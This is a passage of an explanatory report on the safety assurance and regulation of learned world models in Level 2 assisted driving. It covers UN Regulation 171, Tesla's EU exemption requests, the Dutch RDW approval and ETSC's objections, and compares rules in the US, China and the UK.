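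The developer could strengthen this link by collecting real mispredictions from cars in use and recreating their conditions on the track. At a failure rate of 1 percent, collecting 59 mispredictions would take about 5,900 crossings, which a large fleet should record quickly. But this works only if the car makes explicit predictions and logs them.

The fragment does not rely on the driver. Doing so would require separate evidence, collected from people who had used this system for months. The case also needs a claim about false hazards, because a car that brakes for everyone on the pavement would satisfy the existing claim. After each update to the world model, the developer has to repeat at least the tests behind the first supporting claim, or show why the old results still apply.

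### Prediction and assurance as different tasks

The assumptions column contains information that a world model does not normally provide. A network may predict a pedestrian's path very well without explicitly recording that the prediction is valid only on dry roads or in good light. Zou, a researcher at the University of York, argues that this is because prediction and assurance are different tasks. Prediction estimates what is likely to happen next, while assurance has to justify confidence that the system stays within acceptable limits, including when sensors degrade or an assumption fails.

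Zou adds that the simulator, the runtime monitor and the safety case may be built on different assumptions about acceptable risk or the conditions in which the car is allowed to operate. In the example above, the safety case assumes a dry road. If the simulator's test scenes include rain and the monitor does not check for it, the three are no longer based on the same operating conditions.

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose a different kind of world model: a common description of the conditions under which a system can operate safely, in a form that people can read and software can check. It combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links, and is meant to support hazard analysis, safety requirements and runtime monitoring. It would describe the limits of a learned predictor rather than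 replace the predictor.

For the pedestrian claim, such a model might contain a link from low sun to mispredictions and another from low sun to failures of the emergency brake. With $g$ for the light conditions, $M$ for a misprediction and $B$ for a failure of the emergency brake, the chance that both fail is

$$P(M,B) = \sum_g P(g)\,P(M \mid g)\,P(B \mid g)$$

if light is the only cause they share. The causal links also indicate which experiment is missing, namely one in which engineers impose low sun and measure both failure rates.

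Zou and colleagues illustrate the method with examples from autonomous driving, mainly hazard analysis and the derivation of safety requirements. These examples do not show that the method makes a car safer. The main difficulty is that people have to know a cause before they can include it, and the Munich and Wisconsin experiments found faults that nobody had written into a requirement. Learned simulators could help if engineers searched the simulated crashes for causes missing from the causal model, though they would again find only the kinds of crash that the simulator can generate.

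## What regulators require

No rule in Europe, the United States, China or the United Kingdom appears to mention world models or limit the error in their predictions. World models in Level 2 cars are subject to more general duties. In most of these places, a carmaker must show before sale that the system's manoeuvres are safe and that the driver can correct them. These duties cover the manoeuvre, the driver's response and the outcome in some detail, but they cover trust only broadly and the prediction hardly at all. Nearly all the rules below concern driver assistance rather than driverless cars.

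### How UN Regulation 171 applies to a world model

The main international text is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe. It sets the conditions for type approval, the official certification a Level 2 system needs before sale. Sixty-one parties to the underlying UN agreement apply it, according to *UN R171* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

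The drafters wanted the regulation to be neutral about technology. Its duties therefore depend on what a world model is for.

| Use of the world model | What the carmaker must do |
|---|---|
| Choosing a manoeuvre in the car | Analyse situations in which a system without any fault creates a safety risk, for instance by misunderstanding its surroundings |
| Training the driving software | Explain the software's architecture and identify the design methods and tools |
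| Testing the driving software | Show that the simulator is credible |

The regulation comes closest to covering mispredictions in its requirements for models that run in the car. Its requirements for training are much weaker. A carmaker that trained its software in a simulator with almost no collisions would have to identify the simulator, but the regulation has no separate requirement for training data.

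Many rules on manoeuvres depend on what the system detects. For example, the car must not start a manoeuvre if it detects a risk of collision in its predicted path. If its world model misses a hazard, the car detects no risk and can comply with the rule while driving into danger. The car must also be designed so that, when it turns at a junction or passes an obstruction, it can respond to road users who may enter its planned path. This requires some form of prediction, but the regulation does not specify how accurate it must be.

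Requirements worded with "shall" apply without exception, but the system only has to "aim to" avoid a collision it has detected. If a car fails an "aim to" requirement, the carmaker can still get approval by explaining the failure and showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven car would pose in comparable situations.

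For lane changes, the regulation replaces prediction with a fixed assumption. The car may move over only if a car approaching from behind would not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and would always stay at least one second behind. If the ego vehicle travels at $v$ and the approaching car at a higher speed $v_r$, the gap must be at least

$$d = (v_r - v)\,A + \frac{(v_r - v)^2}{2 \times 3} + v \times 1$$

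$A$ is 0.4 seconds if the ego vehicle, while moving sideways towards the lane marking, has detected the full width of the approaching car for at least one second before starting to cross the marking. Otherwise, $A$ is 1.4 seconds. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 100 km/h and the approaching car at 130 km/h, the gap must be 43 metres in the first case and 51 metres in the second. If the sensors detect no approaching car, the system must assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at the legal maximum speed or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. This assumption protects against a missed hazard regardless of what the world model predicts.

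The regulation sets no comparable numerical limit on how often a car may brake for a false hazard. It does require braking to stay manageable for the driver and the traffic behind, unless safety requires harder braking. Braking hard for a shadow breaks this rule.

### What the approval tests can show

The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, audits the carmaker's safety analysis and processes, then conducts or witnesses tests on a track and on public roads. The carmaker declares the maximum speed at which the system can avoid a collision in scenarios such as a stationary car or a crossing pedestrian. The system must succeed in at least 90 percent of the corresponding tests to count as having a capability.

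The carmaker documents the 90 percent, and the authority checks it with very few runs. Each basic test takes place at least twice. If one of the two runs fails, there is a third, and the system passes with two successes. A system that succeeds with probability $p$ in each independent run therefore passes with probability

$$P(\text{pass}) = p^2 + 2p^2(1-p) = p^2(3-2p)$$

A system that avoids the collision 90 percent of the time passes the test about 97 percent of the time, and one that avoids it only half the time still passes half the time. The authority would need 29 runs without a failure to demonstrate 90 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence. It can demand more runs, but most of the evidence for reliability comes from the carmaker's own documents.

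The pedestrian test also requires little prediction. A dummy crosses in a straight line at a constant 5 km/h, starting when the car is at least four seconds away. Further tests vary the dummy's size, speed and angle, but its speed stays constant during each run. A forecast that assumes constant speed and direction would predict all these crossings correctly. The dummy never hesitates at the kerb, turns back or suddenly starts to run, although a world model is most useful in such cases. The authority may add harder tests.

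One required test closely resembles the Volvo experiment. The test car follows another car at 70 km/h, and the lead car changes lanes three seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle. In the Volvo experiment, a similar manoeuvre revealed an object on the track, and 28 percent of drivers hit it. The regulation tests whether the car can avoid the collision without help, but not whether a driver who has come to trust the car would step in. Above the speed that the carmaker has declared, the driver has to avoid the collision.

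### Simulated evidence

Carmakers may use simulated tests as part of the evidence if they submit a credibility assessment. The assessment should document the simulator's data, assumptions and versions, identify the inputs that most affect the results, and compare simulated with physical results. The carmaker proposes and justifies how large a difference is acceptable. The authority may run physical tests to check.

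A world model can easily meet some of these expectations. For example, engineers should be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, which they can do by saving the software version and the random seed. The regulation also recommends estimating the uncertainty that comes from the model's structure and carrying it through to the test result, which is much harder. The simulator from comma.ai has two billion parameters, and few of them correspond to a physical quantity that an engineer could measure.

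The hardest recommendation to meet is that validation tests should give confidence that the simulator performs equally well in scenarios outside the validation set. Oefinger and colleagues examined two world models, and neither had the evidence this would require. Most of this part of the regulation uses "should" rather than "shall", so its effect depends largely on how strictly an authority applies it.

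### The driver's eyes, hands and trust

UN Regulation 171 requires the system to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. Looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. The table shows the longest delays that the regulation's original version permits above 10 km/h.

| Response to a driver who keeps looking away | Latest time after the driver looks away | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
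|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 seconds | 69 m |
| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 111 m |
| Instruction to take control | 13 seconds | 181 m |
| The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 18 seconds | 250 m |

These limits prevent long inattention but allow glances that are far too long for a sudden hazard. In the earlier example of an obstacle 40 metres ahead at 50 km/h, the driver could wait only 0.4 seconds. The system must issue a hands-on request within 5 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, or within 10 if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road.

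The drafters acknowledge that drivers trust systems more and supervise them less as the systems improve, and that current monitoring cannot directly detect when a driver is thinking about something else. Carmakers must have a strategy against overreliance, but the regulation doesn't require them to measure trust or test drivers who have used the system for months.

The driver must also be able to correct the car safely at any time, taking reaction time into account. The regulation doesn't prescribe a reaction time, and the one chosen can decide the result. In the same example, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop, while one who needs 2.72 seconds cannot. The regulation does set a maximum force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five kilograms, for overriding the system by steering. This limits the resistance that participants in the study by George and colleagues disliked.

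Since July 2026, EU law has also required every new car to have a system that warns drivers who are distracted while driving manually, whether or not the car offers Level 2 assistance.

### Reporting and updates after sale

A carmaker must notify the authority of a collision as soon as practical if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it and the collision either injured someone badly enough to need medical help or set off an airbag or similar restraint. This rule covers some crashes that Tesla's collision categories could miss, such as one that hurts a pedestrian without setting off a restraint. The carmaker must then investigate whether the system contributed to the collision.

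The carmaker must also report, at least once a year, the distance driven with the system, the number of known serious collisions, how often the car stopped because the driver did not respond, and how often the system switched itself off. It does not have to report near misses, needless braking or successful driver interventions, so the authority cannot calculate from these reports how often drivers fail to intervene when the system misses a hazard.

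Carmakers must notify the authority of changes to the approved system, and the authority decides whether the changes require new tests. Retraining a world model could change the car's behaviour everywhere, even if engineers only meant to correct how it handles one junction. All 41 parties present voted for a 2025 supplement that gives authorities guidance on sharing incident information through a common database.

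### What the amendments allow

The original version of UN R171 required hands on the wheel and reserved space for rules on manoeuvres that the car starts itself. The first major revision, the 01 series of amendments, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It allows cars to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip hands-on requests under certain conditions (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2024).

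GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists a proposed supplement that would extend hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h and improve safety management after sale. It would also clarify how to deal with the repeatability of "non-rule-based" algorithms, the closest the UN texts come to addressing learned planners. The UN working party adopted the supplement in May 2026 and forwarded it for a vote in November.

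The next revision, the 02 series, would allow more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car, while strengthening driver monitoring. The working party sent it to a vote in June 2026. The 01 series took six months to become binding after the UN notified countries of the proposal. On that timetable, the 02 series could take effect in the last days of December 2026 at the earliest.

Several countries questioned the pace of the revisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China's representative asked in January 2026 whether anyone had shown that the earlier versions were safe enough. Norway raised a similar question and worried that the new features would make driver assistance too much like automated driving. The head of the drafting group replied that the revisions add new uses and do not correct safety deficiencies, but this reply provides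 no evidence that the earlier versions work. The United Kingdom and Japan have also said they want to pause the work, according to ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026).

### Why Tesla asked for exemptions

Tesla could not get its system approved under UN Regulation 171 alone. In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla argues that its neural network chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, and that this is incompatible with deterministic rules. It adds that the rules prevent manoeuvres the network has learned to perform safely, and that they make the system less useful, so fewer people benefit.

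Two officials at RDW, which approved the system in the Netherlands, give narrower technical reasons in *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026). They write that engineers sometimes have no practical way to hold a large learned model to specific limits, and that traditional tests assume more repeatability than such a model offers. A fixed network gives the same output for exactly the same input, but no two track runs have exactly the same light, speed and position, and a tiny difference may lead to a different manoeuvre.

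Tesla made five requests:

| Tesla asks that the system may | Examples of Tesla's evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres and skip hands-on requests on highways if it can monitor the driver's eyes | Fewer collisions and fewer signs of fatigue than in manual driving |
| Do the same on other roads | Fewer collisions on each road type; drives on fixed routes in six European cities |
| Start a manoeuvre even if it has detected inattention or is warning the driver | Few lane changes soon after a warning |
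| Exceed the normal limit on sideways acceleration | 55 to 75 percent fewer events of at least 3 metres per second squared than in manual driving |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to suit the traffic | 708 European driving samples in which the system exceeded the limit |

Only some of these requests follow from the use of a neural network. Conventional software could cap the speed or sideways acceleration after the network has chosen a path, as the rule-based envelopes described earlier do. Omitting prompts to hold the wheel has even less to do with how the planner works. RDW says Ford obtained an exemption for hands-off motorway driving through the same procedure.

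A strict limit on sideways acceleration can make a learned planner less safe. At 5 metres per second squared, a car can move two metres sideways in 0.9 seconds. At 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 1.15 seconds, so a car at 50 km/h travels 3.6 metres further before it completes the same move. The original regulation permits values above 3 under certain conditions, for instance if the car informs the driver and stays within the speed limit.

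The evidence for allowing the system to start manoeuvres despite a warning is less convincing. In North America, only 0.6 percent of the system's lane changes, or about three million of 513 million, began within seven seconds after it had asked the driver to look at the road. Such lane changes are rare, but this doesn't show that they are safe. Tesla could support its request better by comparing their collision rate with that of lane changes made while the driver was attentive.

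### At least as safe as what?

Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, the law on vehicle approval, allows exemptions for new technology that is incompatible with existing rules. The carmaker must explain the incompatibility, describe the safety measures, and present test results that show at least the same level of safety and environmental protection as the requirements it seeks an exemption from.

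This standard calls for a particular comparison. Let $r_{\text{ex}}$ be the collision rate with an exemption, $r_{\text{rule}}$ the rate for the same system if it follows the rule, and $r_{\text{man}}$ the rate for manual driving. Article 39 requires

$$r_{\text{ex}} \le r_{\text{rule}}$$

whereas Tesla's main collision statistics compare $r_{\text{ex}}$ with $r_{\text{man}}$. Suppose manual driving leads to 1.0 collisions per million kilometres, the system without hands-on requests to 0.5, and the same system with them to 0.4. The exemption would then raise collisions by 25 percent, even though the system halves them compared with manual driving.

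A trial that gave similar drivers the same software with and without hands-on requests could directly test whether the requests reduce crashes. In the Volvo track experiment, requiring hands on the wheel did not clearly reduce crashes, so an exemption from the rule may add little risk. But the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the rule.

In its first statement on the approval, RDW said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems because of its strict driver monitoring. In June 2026, it said the system was at least as safe as those systems. Either claim would be closer to the Article 39 standard than a comparison with manual driving, but RDW has not published the figures behind either one.

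### Eighteen months of assessment

RDW assessed the system for more than 18 months. First it compared the technology with the existing rules and defined the exemptions. Then it examined Tesla's data, studies and test reports, and checked them with its own tests. RDW reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in dense city traffic and extreme weather. Its data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics.

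Such tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot measure a crash rate. If all 3,000 hours had been on public roads at an average of 40 km/h, the cars would have covered 120,000 kilometres. Tesla's European customers have about one collision per million miles (1.6 million kilometres) when driving manually. A system that crashed five times as often would still have about a 69 percent chance of completing that test distance without a collision.

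RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. At the customers' rate, cars would have about one collision over that distance. That distance is still too short to tell whether the system makes crashes more or less common, but it may be enough to compare more frequent events such as hard braking.

RDW's work continued after the provisional approval in April 2026. Gouweleeuw and Mostert's outline includes assessing how software updates affect the exemptions. Tesla's monthly reports would help most with that assessment if they included both collisions and the errors that drivers correct.

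### The safety council's objections

ETSC objects to both the evidence and the procedure. It sent RDW nine questions in April 2026 and wrote to the European Commission two weeks later. The table compares some of its questions with what RDW has said publicly.

| ETSC's question | RDW's public position |
|---|---|
| Can RDW publish its evidence that the system improves safety? | Carmakers share commercially sensitive information, so RDW cannot always disclose details; it tested the system itself |
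| How does the car know that the driver's hands are free to take over? | Sensors monitor the driver's eyes and whether the hands are available |
| Did testing cover other EU countries? | The assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe |
| Did RDW consider the US investigations? | The US and European software versions are not comparable |
| How did RDW assess overreliance after weeks or months of use? | The car monitors the driver continuously and strictly |
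| How does RDW monitor safety after approval? | Tesla reports monthly, and RDW can investigate or impose measures |

The answer on overreliance is the weakest. Strict monitoring can keep drivers' eyes on the road, but most of the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking at the object. RDW has not described a test with drivers who had used the system for months. It also has not said how reliably the car can tell whether a driver is holding a phone.

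RDW's point about software versions also applies to Tesla's North American collision statistics. If the US version is too different for NHTSA's findings to matter in Europe, those statistics are weak evidence there too. Accepting them means giving NHTSA's investigations the same weight. RDW can partly avoid this problem by relying on European data, but that data covers far fewer kilometres.

Driver monitoring is also disputed in the US. Popa's *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (2026) reports that a congressman asked NHTSA whether Tesla's monitoring works. Videos of sleeping drivers show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often, and they may not apply to the European version. The article also reports that Tesla asked for the European safety file to remain sealed, which makes these questions harder for outsiders to settle.

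In a June letter, ETSC (2026) urged ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had publicly answered a set of safety questions. Belgium and Denmark had recognised it two days before the letter. According to ETSC (2026), the Danish motoring association FDM said its own assessment had found a serious error in the system's behaviour.

Under Article 40, the Commission must immediately begin adapting the general rules once it authorises the technology. ETSC argues that an EU-wide exemption would therefore let a closed committee decide the future of hands-off driving in European cities without a public debate. The confidentiality of Tesla's data does not fully answer this objection, because RDW could protect the source code and still publish the test scenarios, the number of failures and the definition of a relevant incident.

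### From 50 to 10 percent over the limit

The sharpest disagreement with other governments concerns speed. According to Claims Journal (2026), the European version has a Contextual Max Speed function that adjusts to the traffic and a Speed Offset function that lets the car drive above the legal limit. Sweden, Finland and Norway raised concerns. Estonia shared them but approved the system because the driver remains responsible.

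ETSC (2026) argues that Speed Offset breaches UN and EU rules and has asked the EU to reject both functions. The original UN regulation supports ETSC on one point. It allows the driver to set a particular maximum speed, but not a default margin above the detected limit. Tesla's summary of its exemption requests covers adjusting to traffic but does not mention such a margin. According to InsideEVs, Tesla says the driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time.

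In November 2026, the margin above the speed limit fell from 50 to 10 percent, which lowers the maximum speed in a 50 km/h zone from 75 to 55 km/h. In the earlier example of an obstacle 40 metres ahead and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds, a car travelling at 55 km/h stops about 40 centimetres short of the obstacle, while one travelling at 75 km/h hits it at about 64 km/h.

Tesla's 708 samples do not resolve the dispute. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the system drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This suggests that it keeps pace with other cars, which is useful on a motorway, where large speed differences can be dangerous. But if most drivers on a street are speeding, matching them gives the system and the supervising driver less time to react when a pedestrian steps out.

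### The meeting on 15 December

An EU-wide authorisation requires a vote by the member states in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. The committee decides by a qualified majority of at least 55 percent of the states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If the Commission refuses authorisation, the provisional approval ends six months later.

The EU committee discussed the request to approve Tesla's assisted-driving system at two earlier meetings without voting. According to Faisal's *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (2026), the agenda for the 15 December meeting is the first to mention a possible vote, and nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in approving the system nationally. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) confirms the date.

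Germany's transport minister backed approval in October, when Tesla also offered to rename the system, according to Stan's *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (2026). The new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, better matches the UN rule against misleading customers about a system's abilities. France has said it will vote in favour, as Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reported on 4 December. The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, not enough to decide the vote.

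The system may still change before it can be sold across the EU. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports that the Commission has confirmed further conditions, including safety-related changes. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), from 1 December, describes a vote at the meeting as possible rather than certain.

### Why the EU AI Act adds little for now

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on high-risk AI, which can include safety components of products that need independent approval. A world model that helps steer a car could fall into this category, but Article 2 exempts products under the vehicle approval laws from most of those duties.

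The EU AI Act affects vehicles indirectly. When the Commission adopts certain further rules under the vehicle approval laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Such rules could fill important gaps for world models. For example, a rule on training data could require a carmaker to check for the survivorship bias that causes a model to leave crashes out of its predictions.

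For now, a carmaker doesn't have to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI separately to sell a Level 2 car. The detailed rules for such cars also come from UN negotiations, which the AI Act does not directly govern. Exempting vehicles avoids two overlapping approvals but leaves learned driving software without the specific data and accuracy requirements that apply to some other high-risk AI.

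### The United States

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without government approval. No federal standard specifically governs Level 2 steering, prediction or driver monitoring. A carmaker can therefore release a driving system based on a world model without first showing NHTSA how it works.

NHTSA's powers apply mainly after sale. It can investigate a defect that creates an unreasonable risk and order a recall even if the car meets every standard, so in principle it can act on mispredictions. But it usually has to wait for complaints or crashes, and must then establish a pattern.

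A standing order on crash reporting provides some of the data. The June 2025 version requires carmakers to report a crash within five days if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the preceding 30 seconds and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. That window is much longer than the UN's five seconds, so it includes more crashes that follow a late takeover. But the order, too, omits mispredictions that the driver corrects.

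The US rule on automatic emergency braking comes closest to setting a limit on false hazards. NHTSA adopted it in 2024, with compliance due from September 2029. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one test and between two parked cars in the other. Automatic braking must not add more than 0.25 g of deceleration (about 2.5 m/s²) in either test.

The needless braking that Tesla drivers described to NHTSA, about 3.4 metres per second squared, would exceed that limit. But the rule covers emergency braking rather than Level 2 driving. Neither test includes the sunshine and shadows that many drivers mentioned, so a car could pass both and still brake for shadows.

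### China and the United Kingdom

China requires government approval before sale. In September 2025, its industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for combined driver assistance, the Chinese term for Level 2 systems. The standard is planned to apply to new models from January 2027, and the final text may differ. The draft combines document checks with tests on tracks and public roads, and requires data recording and monitoring of the driver's hands and eyes. It also covers risks that arise without any component failure, so it could apply to mispredictions.

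Since February 2025, Chinese carmakers have also had to file software updates with the authorities before sending them to cars. One update to NIO's system, for example, can reach 700,000 vehicles. Filing gives regulators a record of what changed, but the record alone does not show that the new version predicts traffic better than the old one.

The United Kingdom also approves vehicles before sale and takes part in the UN negotiations. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates cars that can legally drive themselves from those that need supervision. A Level 2 system does not qualify as self-driving, so the driver remains responsible. The Act also creates offences for marketing that could make people think a supervised car drives itself. These offences address overtrust caused by marketing, but not the overtrust that builds up through months of smooth driving.

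### The systems compared

| System | Before sale | After sale | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171, as applied in the EU | Audit, track tests and road tests; exemptions need evidence of equivalent safety | Notification of serious collisions, annual reports, and review of relevant changes; monthly reports in the Tesla case | Hands and eyes; a request to look at the road within 5 seconds in the original version |
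| United States | The carmaker certifies its own cars; no federal standard specific to Level 2 | Crash reports, defect investigations and recalls | No federal requirement for Level 2 |
| China (draft of September 2025, with existing update rules) | Government approval; document checks, track tests and road tests | Data recording, filing of software updates, and recalls | Hands and eyes |
| United Kingdom | Vehicle approval; Level 2 does not count as self-driving | Recalls; offences for misleading marketing under the 2024 Act | Hands and eyes for systems approved under UN Regulation 171 |
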